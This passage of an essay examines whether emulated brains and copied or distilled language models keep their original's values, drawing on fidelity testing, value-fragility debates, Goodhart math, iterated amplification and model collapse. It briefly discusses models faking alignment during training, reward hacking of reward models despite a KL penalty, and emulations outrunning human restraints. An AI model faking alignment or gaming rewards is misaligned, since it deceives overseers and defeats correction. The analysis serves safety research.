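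Deep brain stimulation offers similar but weaker evidence. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into a small region of the brain, usually to treat movement problems. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who became manic under stimulation. With the current off, he was lucid but bedridden, and in that state he decided to have it switched on again and to live in a psychiatric hospital. Such cases may be unusual. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that the literature on personality change after stimulation rests on very few first-hand studies. Patients also often reduce their dopamine drugs after the operation, which makes it hard to tell what changed their behaviour.

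### What it would cost to scan the proteins

In the online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the researcher known as davidad argues that an emulation can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. People react in a fraction of a second, so single neurons must respond faster still. In that time, a chemical can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. All other fast signals must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. So the brain's information processing must take place in membranes and synapses.

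But membranes are full of proteins that control how neurons respond, including the receptors that dopamine acts on. Davidad thinks there are at least dozens of importantly different kinds, and that there is about a 70% chance they will be an obstacle to the project. A scan that recorded how densely each kind covers each neuron would capture much of why some people are more sensitive to dopamine than others, but not how the supply of dopamine changes with circumstances.

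A reader of the dialogue objects that most of what we care about takes minutes rather than seconds, which leaves time for slower chemistry. This seems right for motives such as resentment, which can build up over weeks. We can't infer from reaction times which molecules resentment depends on.

The dialogue's cost estimates show how expensive the proteins are. To see them, technicians would attach fluorescent labels and swell the tissue elevenfold in each direction. The brain and spinal cord would grow from about 1,400 cubic centimetres to 1.9 cubic metres. A suitable microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the scan would take

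1.9 / 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time.

Finishing the scan in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, costing $120 billion. Scanning with powerful X-rays would need only about $3 billion of equipment, but X-rays can distinguish very few labels. The cheaper method would be enough only if researchers could predict the proteins from the shapes of the cells. Researchers short of money would have a strong reason to hope they could, but they would have to scan samples with the microscopes to find out.

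The dialogue also mentions that the software might not reproduce how synapses change, which could leave the first emulation unable to form new memories, like H.M. By Corkin's account, H.M. stayed courteous for decades, so an emulation with this fault might keep the values it started with. But it would be unable to learn that it had hurt someone and do better next time.

### A cortex without its drives

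Some people who worry about AI risk fear that a research project might get a simulated cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, working first, find it useful, and stop there. The cortex has a fairly uniform structure, so a good model of one patch might work for much of the rest. It is also easier to check whether a simulated cortex can solve problems than whether an emulation gets angry at the right times. A cortex running alone might keep much of the intellect, but it would lack some of what makes people care about one another, and having all of that is the main reason to trust an emulation.

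Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, has proposed dividing the brain into a learning system and a steering system, which makes this worry more precise. The learning system includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. It makes up about 96% of the brain by his estimate, and it begins life with nothing useful in it. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely determine its structure. It generates hunger, pain and, he believes, the innate basis of social feelings. Its signals train the learning system in what to seek and avoid. On this view, a girl comes to care about fairness because her steering system has rewarded some thoughts and punished others over many years.

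An adult's cortex should then already contain many learned values. This fits the clinical record, since the vmPFC that EVR lost is part of the cortex. So a cortex-only copy of an adult would keep more than her intellect. It might start out with much of her character but have nothing to sustain it. If the copy kept learning, whatever signals its operators supplied in place of her own drives would gradually retrain it. There is no clinical evidence of how this would go, because nobody survives without a brainstem.

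A builder might connect the cortex to a generic steering system. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest something similar for the spinal cord, since an emulated brain might learn to use a generic one over months of rehabilitation. A generic steering system could work for drives that are nearly the same in everyone. But if people differ in how strongly they feel fear or sympathy, the emulation might slowly become more like the average person.

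Engineers could also use machine learning to fill the gaps, adjusting the unknown parts until the whole emulation performs well. But performance is easier to measure than likeness to a particular person, so this would tend to make the emulation more capable without making it more faithful. It might behave like the original person for half a minute but diverge over days, as the artificial parts learned differently from the ones they replaced. The dialogue about davidad's proposal uses the word "humanish" for systems that seem human but work differently. One participant expects experiments to expose such systems, citing Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many things is to be them. The principle is more persuasive when the tests are varied and demanding than when they are few and easy.

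### Whether an emulation would care about its original

Wyeth is more hopeful in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. The essay makes two main claims. The more cautious one, weak upload sufficiency, is that most emulations would have some concern for the people they were copied from. If this is true, even an emulation that became the most powerful agent in the world would protect the person it came from and would not let anyone take them apart for raw materials. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an emulation can share its original's aims almost perfectly. Wyeth thinks this is roughly true of some people and not of others.

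The essay allows for exceptions, such as an emulation that is tortured, or one that runs 10,000 times faster than its surroundings until it goes insane. Otherwise, Wyeth does not defend the weak claim, having never seen a solid argument against it. Much of the support comes from imagining how Wyeth's own emulation would feel.

The weak claim is plausible for an accurate emulation of an ordinary person, since most people have some concern even for strangers. But it includes no estimate of how much detail an emulation could lose and still have that concern. Lockwood's patients with vmPFC damage worked about as hard as other people for their own reward but less hard for a stranger's. An emulation with a similar fault might look after the person it was copied from only while it thought of her as itself.

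### Replicas built from interviews

Some researchers copy people without examining their brains. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would remember the event or admit that it could not. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so, as with a distilled student, many different agents could have produced the same outputs.

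In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered questions as each person. These replicas matched people's answers to a long social survey 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the replicas were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. In real-money games about sharing and cooperation, the corresponding figure, a correlation, was 0.66.

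A larger set of tests was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared people with their replicas on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and the replica's was about 0.2, so the replicas accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The replicas' answers also varied less than the people's.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because agreement and correlation measure different things. If 90% of people say that it is wrong to keep a lost wallet, a replica that always calls it wrong will agree with them 90% of the time, but its answers will give no information about who would keep the wallet. Most people profess similar values, so a replica can score well on moral questions by repeating the common view. To copy one person's values, it has to match her where she differs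 from other people, in what she does as well as what she says.

### Tests that could detect a change of values

Linssen and Koene want standard tests of an emulation's fidelity, which they define as how closely its characteristics correspond to the person's. One group of tests would compare the simulated network's activity with a biological brain's, including how often neurons fire and how they respond to stimuli. The other would compare the emulation with the person on memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding. The goal is for their profiles to match, so an emulation of a dyslexic woman should be dyslexic too.

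Most of the tests they describe would probably miss a change of values. Mazes and memory tasks measure ability. Questions about private memories would confirm whose brain it was, but EVR could have answered those. The Stroop test, in which people must name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word itself, measures one kind of restraint but involves no temptation. Someone can also pass a test of reading other people's feelings without caring about those people.

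Self-description is also unreliable. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* reports that few patients mention their compulsions unless a doctor asks, and that doctors linked the disorders to dopamine agonists only several years after the newer drugs came into use. An emulation might fail to notice that it had changed, or might describe its old character from memory.

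Linssen and Koene mention tests of prosocial behaviour but don't choose one. Lockwood's task would be a good choice, because it measures how much effort a person will make for a stranger and, separately, for herself. The woman would have to take it before the scan, because the scan destroys her brain. Her relatives could also talk with the emulation over several months and rate its honesty and kindness, as relatives do for patients with dementia.

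The Carboncopies Foundation insists on looking inside the model, since the wrong mechanism can produce the right behaviour. Even before the emulation faces a temptation, such a check might show that its neurons respond abnormally to dopamine. But Linssen and Koene point out that researchers cannot yet interpret most neural activity, so researchers might find a difference without knowing whether it affects anything the original person valued.

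Even a perfect copy might change its goals. Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs and desires to shift once someone no longer has a biological body, and they suggest testing as soon as possible after the upload. An uploaded woman who learns she cannot starve may reasonably care less about money, and a test would record this as lower fidelity.

They also suggest running the same model with different settings, which would help separate the two causes. Researchers could make a detailed emulation and a coarser one from a single scan, then repeatedly give both the same chance to cheat a stranger. Since both would have been through the same upload, a consistent difference in how often they cheated would have to come from the missing detail. If they cheated equally often, the coarser model might be good enough in that respect, although the comparison wouldn't show the effect of anything the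 scan had failed to record. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement on the moral status of an emulation. If each copy is a person, the experiment would mean creating people in order to tempt them, which might not be acceptable.

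## How much error in a copy's values is too much

An emulation that cheats strangers slightly more often than the original person did has kept most of her honesty. A rounded chat model that refuses 97 of 100 harmful requests, where the original refused 98, has kept most of its caution. Errors this small matter little in ordinary use. Some writers on AI safety argue that they could still be disastrous in a copy powerful enough to decide the future alone, because it would search for whatever outcome is best according to its slightly wrong values.

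### The argument that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out a single human value could make the future nearly worthless. He claims this is true of more than one value, though not of every value. One of his examples is a mind that has almost all of human morality but lacks boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels as if it has helped a friend without helping anyone. He also imagines an agent that values discoveries but not conscious experience, and fills the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he isn't sure this is possible.

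Yudkowsky adds that lost values will not come back by themselves. A copy that has forgotten some geography will find out when it takes a wrong turn, but one that can no longer get bored will be content with repetition and see no reason to change. The partial upload that Wyeth hopes for might be an exception, because it would still want to match its original and could ask what it was missing.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that these examples all set some component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. She compares values with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look human, but programs that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might, and a person writing down human values from memory might likewise leave out a component. Grace expects a system that learns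 values from many examples to end up close to them. Her main exception is a system that understands it is in training and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, since its real values could be almost anything.

### Wrong weights and missing components

A small calculation shows how much the kind of error can matter. Suppose a woman cares equally about friendship and discovery, and would find a life with only one of them worthless. She has 10 units of time to divide, and the worth of spending x on friendship is

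√(x × (10 − x)).

Her best choice is 5 units for each. A copy of her gives friendship a weight of w instead of one half, so it chooses x, the number of units it spends on friendship, to maximize x^w × (10 − x)^(1−w). This leads it to spend 10w units on friendship. By her standards, the copy's life is 2√(w(1 − w)) times as good as the best possible life.

| Copy's weight on friendship | Share of achievable value, by the original's standards |
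|---|---|
| 0.5 (no error) | 100% |
| 0.6 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 20% |
| 1 (discovery missing) | 0% |

Near the correct weight, even a noticeable error lowers the worth of the woman's life by almost nothing, which supports Grace. The last row, where all the worth is lost, is Yudkowsky's case. That total loss also depends on her needing both things. If the worth of her life were √x + √(10 − x), either one could partly make up for the other, and a copy that ignored discovery would still achieve 71% of the maximum worth.

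Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result about missing components in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Their agent has a goal that increases with some of the things people value and omits the rest. If its optimization settles on a final state, everything omitted ends at its lowest possible level, because the agent's resources are limited and any it spends on an omitted good could go toward its goal instead. The harm depends on how bad that lowest level is. If the law guaranteed everyone a day off each week, an employer's software that ignored rest would still leave people that day.

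Several of the changes described in earlier sections look more like a value given the wrong weight than a value lost. Patients with vmPFC damage in Lockwood's study still worked for a stranger, but they wanted a larger reward for a given effort. The rounding errors Kaya studied changed how often models complied with harmful requests, usually by a few percentage points. But an emulation that left out dopamine, or a cortex running without its drives, could lose a value entirely. So could a student model never trained on a situation where that value mattered.

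*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes a stronger claim by Yudkowsky, who expects that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. But changing one character in a short formula can greatly alter its meaning, for example by turning a plus into a minus. Rounding a network changes billions of weights slightly and rarely has such an abrupt effect. So the claim is more worrying for a copy whose makers wrote its values as a formula than for one whose values are spread through a network.

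### Other people's values as a yardstick

Grace describes human values as a region rather than a single point, because people differ in what they value. Even the same person might reach different values depending on how their reflection happened to go. Grace argues that if a copy's values fall inside the human region, a future it controls need not be worse than one controlled by some other human.

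One way to judge copying error is to compare how much the copy differs from the original with how much two people usually differ, or how much one person differs from herself at another time. In Park's interview study, people matched only 81% of their own survey answers two weeks later. A copy that matched 90% of someone's original answers would match them better than people in the study matched their own.

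Carlsmith asks whether other people would pass the test that Yudkowsky sets for AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that have no connection to reality, both of which Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, make similar choices in most everyday situations. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the map.

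The argument for fragility applies to any difference in values, however small. Taken strictly, it implies that almost everybody's values are unsafe, including the ones you will have next year after reading a few books. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would produce a far better future than an AI that cared only about paperclips. But anyone who rejects it needs a reason, such as evidence that people's values converge when they think for longer, and the same reason might apply to a slightly inaccurate copy. If the strict version is right, perfect copying would not help much, because the original would also be unsafe from everyone else's point of view.

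Being within the human range is also a low standard, because the range includes Joseph Stalin. An online essay, *3. Uploading*, uses that example to argue that even a perfect emulation would not be aligned with anyone except its original. Police, courts and locks restrain people of ordinary ability, but they might not restrain an emulation that could think much faster than the police or make thousands of copies of itself. The essay concludes that uploading people before solving AI alignment would be more dangerous than AI itself. That seems too strong as a general claim, since a lone emulation running at normal speed on someone else's computer would have less power than most people. Still, it follows that less error is tolerable as the copy gains power and other people lose the ability to correct it.

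An overall measure of how far a copy's values are from the original's also doesn't show which values differ. Two people may disagree about how much to give to charity, but hardly anyone is incapable of boredom, so a copy could be close to its original by such a measure and still differ from her in a way that no human does. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses a similar worry that training gives an AI a tangle of inhuman drives, which happen to earn high rewards in training but lead to catastrophe in unfamiliar conditions.

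Finally, people's faults partly offset one another. A town of a million people includes some who are too harsh and others who are too lenient, and an election or a jury averages their judgments. But a million copies of one model all have the same fault, so averaging their judgments doesn't correct it.

### Searching for the best option

Some AI systems write many answers to a question and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. An agent does much the same when it considers many plans and carries out its favourite. Considering more plans makes the agent more likely to find a better one, but also more likely to find one it badly overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

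Let V be an option's true value to the original and X the copy's error about it, so the copy sees V + X. Suppose both follow bell curves centred on zero and are independent, and the spread of V is 1 and that of X is s. Among options to which the copy gives a score of u, the average true value is u/(1 + s²). If the best of n options has an average true value of m_n, the copy's favourite has an average score of m_n × √(1 + s²). The true value of the copy's favourite is therefore, on average,

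m_n × √(1 + s²) / (1 + s²) = m_n / √(1 + s²).

However many options there are, the copy gets 1/√(1 + s²) of what the original could have got, where s is the spread of the error divided by the spread of the value. That is 89% when s is 0.5 and 71% when s is 1. The copy still does better with more options to choose from. When s is 0.5, its choice from 100 options is on average 2.2 standard deviations better than the average option, out of a possible 2.5, and its choice from a million is 4.3 better, out of a possible 4.9.

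The copy does much worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve. For example, an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, has a spread of 0.87. With a bell-curve error of the same spread, the copy would get 76% of the achievable value, but with this one it gets only about a tenth when it chooses from 1,000 options. Among a million options, the largest error is typically above 100, while the best true value is about 4.9. The copy therefore nearly always picks the option it overrates most, whose true value is close to average. It gets less than 1% of the achievable value, which is less in absolute terms than it would get with fewer options.

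*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the difference informally. If error follows a bell curve, each further unit of error is much rarer than the last, so a very high score most likely combines high value with high error. If error has a heavy tail, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, and value contributes nothing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both cases for independent value and error. If the error's tail is heavy, and heavier than the value's by a sufficient margin, the average value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for a random option as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value rises without limit.

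The usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model is meant to limit the effect of errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail when those errors have heavy tails. Suppose an answer whose reward is 1,000 too high normally appears once in a billion responses. Raising its frequency to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If an answer whose reward is a million too high appears once in 10¹⁸ responses, raising its frequency to 1 in 100,000 adds the same 10 with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. A model can therefore get a very high reward while barely changing and becoming no more useful.

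Existing reward models don't seem to have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues had two of them score tens of thousands of texts, and most of the score distributions resembled bell curves. They also searched for texts that one of the models overrates. A chat model that used the best result 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in reward, while moving more than 13 nats from its original behavior. But the scores mix value with error, so they are only indirect evidence about error. Shewale and colleagues' compressed judges flipped some verdicts even at wide margins, which suggests that their errors have a heavier tail than a bell curve, though not necessarily one heavy enough for Kwa's result to apply.

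The assumption of independence is probably wrong too, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of smiles, which usually indicate happiness but wouldn't in a world full of smiling dummies. Likewise, a copy is most accurate in the kinds of situation its makers tested, and an agent that searches widely will find options unlike any of them. Its errors would then be largest where it makes most of its choices. A copy that only chooses among familiar options can safely have much larger errors than one that invents its own.

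### Copies of copies

Errors can also grow when people make copies from other copies. Suppose each copy adds a random error with a typical size of σ, equally likely to point either way. After n generations, the errors have partly cancelled and their total is typically

σ√n.

If each copy also adds a constant bias b in the same direction, the total bias after n generations is nb. With σ at 1 and b at 0.5, the random error is larger than the bias after one generation, and the two are equal after four. After 100 generations, the random error is about 10 and the bias is 50.

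A bias too small to notice in one copy can dominate the total error over a long series of successive copies. To detect it early, researchers could make many copies of the same original and average their errors. With 16 independently made copies, the random part of the average shrinks from 1 to 0.25, and a bias of 0.5 begins to show.

Even errors with no preferred direction can produce a steady decline if the original is near one end of a scale. In an earlier example, noise that flipped a tenth of a model's refusals and a tenth of its acceptances cut its refusal rate from 90% to 82%. If the same noise affects each later copy, the next refuses 76% of requests and the tenth refuses 54%. The rate approaches 50%, where decisions are no better than coin tosses. A firm commitment starts further from 50% than a weak one, so it can fall further.

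Repeated copying doesn't always accumulate error. Copying a file exactly adds none, and rounding an already rounded model again with the same step size changes nothing. The danger is greatest when each generation involves new training.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano's plan for aligning advanced AI, iterated distillation and amplification, involves many rounds of such training. It starts with a model that imitates a careful person. In the amplification step, the person tackles harder questions with the help of many copies of the model. To judge whether a bridge is safe, for instance, she might ask one copy to check the steel, another to estimate the wind and a third to look for flaws in what the others report. Together they are slow, but they should be able to do more than she or the model could alone. In the distillation step, engineers train a new model to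 give the same answers quickly. She then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats:

A_(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A_n)),

where H is the person and A_n is the model after n rounds.

The case for safety works like a proof by induction. If the current model is trustworthy, the person and her assistants should be trustworthy as a group, and so should the next model if it imitates the group faithfully. This requires every round of imitation to preserve alignment. If each round had an independent 1% chance of losing it, the chance of preserving it through 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For a 90% chance, the risk per round would have to be about 0.1%. None of the distillation experiments described earlier came close to that precision. In Tang and Yen's experiment, two students of one teacher differed by 12 percentage points in how often they complied with a standard set of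 harmful requests.

Errors need not add up, however, because the person takes part in every round and may correct some of them. If a round leaves a fraction r of the earlier error in place and adds a new bias b, the total error approaches

b / (1 − r).

If b is 0.5, correcting a tenth of the error in each round (r = 0.9) keeps the total from exceeding 5. Without correction, it would reach 50 after 100 rounds. The assistants can also check one another, which removes independent mistakes more easily than shared ones. But the person sees less of the work as the models become more capable, so she may correct a good share of the errors in early rounds and hardly any in later ones, when a failure would do the most harm.

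### What happens when models train on models

Studies of model collapse offer some evidence about repeated imitation. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe what happens when developers train each new model on the output of earlier ones. Common patterns become more common, rare ones disappear, and the output becomes less varied, sometimes within a few generations. They write the training data for round t as

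D_t = (1 − λ) × D_0 + λ × p_t,

where D_0 is the original human data, p_t is the output of the current model and λ is the share of model output in the mixture.

If λ is 1, so that no human data remain, a language model eventually gives the same output every time. Each output's chance of being the one that survives equals its original probability. Suppose 1% of a model's stories about office life include someone refusing a bribe, and each new model learns the exact frequencies in 100 stories written by the previous one. The chance that the first 100 stories contain no refusal is 0.99¹⁰⁰, again 37%. If that happens, no later model will ever write one. Otherwise, refusals will almost certainly either disappear later or come to appear in every story. Of 100 such series of models, about 99 will end with no refusals and one with a refusal in every story. The average over all the series is still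 1%, so the errors are unbiased, but every series has lost the original's behaviour.

Common settings for generating text add a bias against rare outputs. Developers often lower a setting called temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. If a model has two options and would pick one of them 1% of the time, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces that to about 0.01%. If the next model is trained on this text, it starts out even less likely to produce the rare output.

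The best-supported remedy that Xie and Hu review is to keep enough of the original human data in every round. Like the correction in Christiano's scheme, this repeatedly pulls the models back toward the same starting point, so a refusal lost in one round can return in the next. The amount of model output that can safely go into the training data seems to depend on the task, and some studies that Xie and Hu cite found collapse even when the proportion was small.

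These studies mostly measure the quality and variety of text or images, so we can only tentatively apply them to values. A value that shows up in everyday answers, such as politeness, might become exaggerated, while one that matters in rare situations might disappear. But a value can also affect many outputs at once, as subliminal learning shows, and might survive even if the rare stories about it are lost. Xie and Hu suggest studying whether behavioural traits persist through several rounds of distillation.

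### Keeping an exact original

The simplest way to stop errors from accumulating is to make every copy from the original. With the earlier figures, the hundredth copy would then have a random error of about 1 and a bias of 0.5, the same as the first. This is easy for a language model because its developers can store the original weights exactly.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that redundant digital storage could preserve a mind's values without loss for millions of years or more. Suppose a computer stores three copies of every bit, regularly compares them, and restores any bit that disagrees with the other two. If each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks, the chance that at least two of the three flip is about 3 in a million. More copies or more frequent checks reduce that chance further, and storing the copies in different places protects against local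 accidents.

A running agent's values can change even if the original is stored exactly, because the agent has to learn. If its values are spread through the same network as its knowledge, new experience may alter both. Forethought therefore proposes starting a fresh copy of the original for each important or unfamiliar decision. The fresh copy has not drifted, but somebody has to tell it what has happened since the original was stored, and what they choose to include could influence its judgement. To guard against this, several fresh copies could receive the information in different ways and then discuss the answer.

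Forethought suggests countering random drift with a majority vote among many systems with different histories. If nine systems each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if all nine inherited the same fault from one lossy copy, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them. Voting therefore filters out random differences between copies, but only a comparison with the original can reveal a shift they all share.

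To check whether a 4-bit copy has kept the values of its 16-bit original, engineers could give both the same temptations and harmful requests, and discard the copy if its answers had shifted. This would be harder in Christiano's scheme, where the later models are supposed to be more capable than the first. If the first model rejects a plan that the hundredth recommends, the reason may be that the hundredth has lost some of the original values, or that the first is not capable enough to evaluate the plan.

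The original's values may also have been wrong. Someone who gave up a prejudice after years of thought would fail a test that compared her values with her younger self's. Forethought warns that very stable institutions could be dangerous if their values were badly chosen or too inflexible. It notes that one extreme way to prevent drift would be to halt progress in philosophy, and a still more extreme way would be to halt technological and social progress as well. Comparing a copy with an exact original is most useful for detecting that something has changed, but somebody still has to judge whether the change was an improvement.

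### When the original is a brain

Error correction can protect an emulation once it exists, but it cannot repair mistakes in the first copy. If the scan missed how strongly a woman's neurons respond to dopamine, error correction will preserve that omission in every later copy. The copies will all match, but that is not evidence that any of them resembles her.

Engineers who doubt a copy of a language model can go back to the original weights and start again. The scanning method described earlier destroys the brain, so nobody could scan it again with a better microscope, but researchers could keep the raw images. If the software had traced a neuron wrongly or misjudged the strength of a connection, later software might correct the mistake from the same images, though it could not recover information about a chemical that the images didn't record.

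A scan that left the brain intact would solve only part of the problem. The woman and her emulation would both keep changing, so after a year nobody could easily tell which differences came from the copying. Nor could anyone reset her to the day of the scan to find out how she would have answered then. Tests she took beforehand would show some of what she valued, to the extent that her answers were consistent. The only other record of her at that time would be her diaries, her past conduct and the memories of people who knew her.
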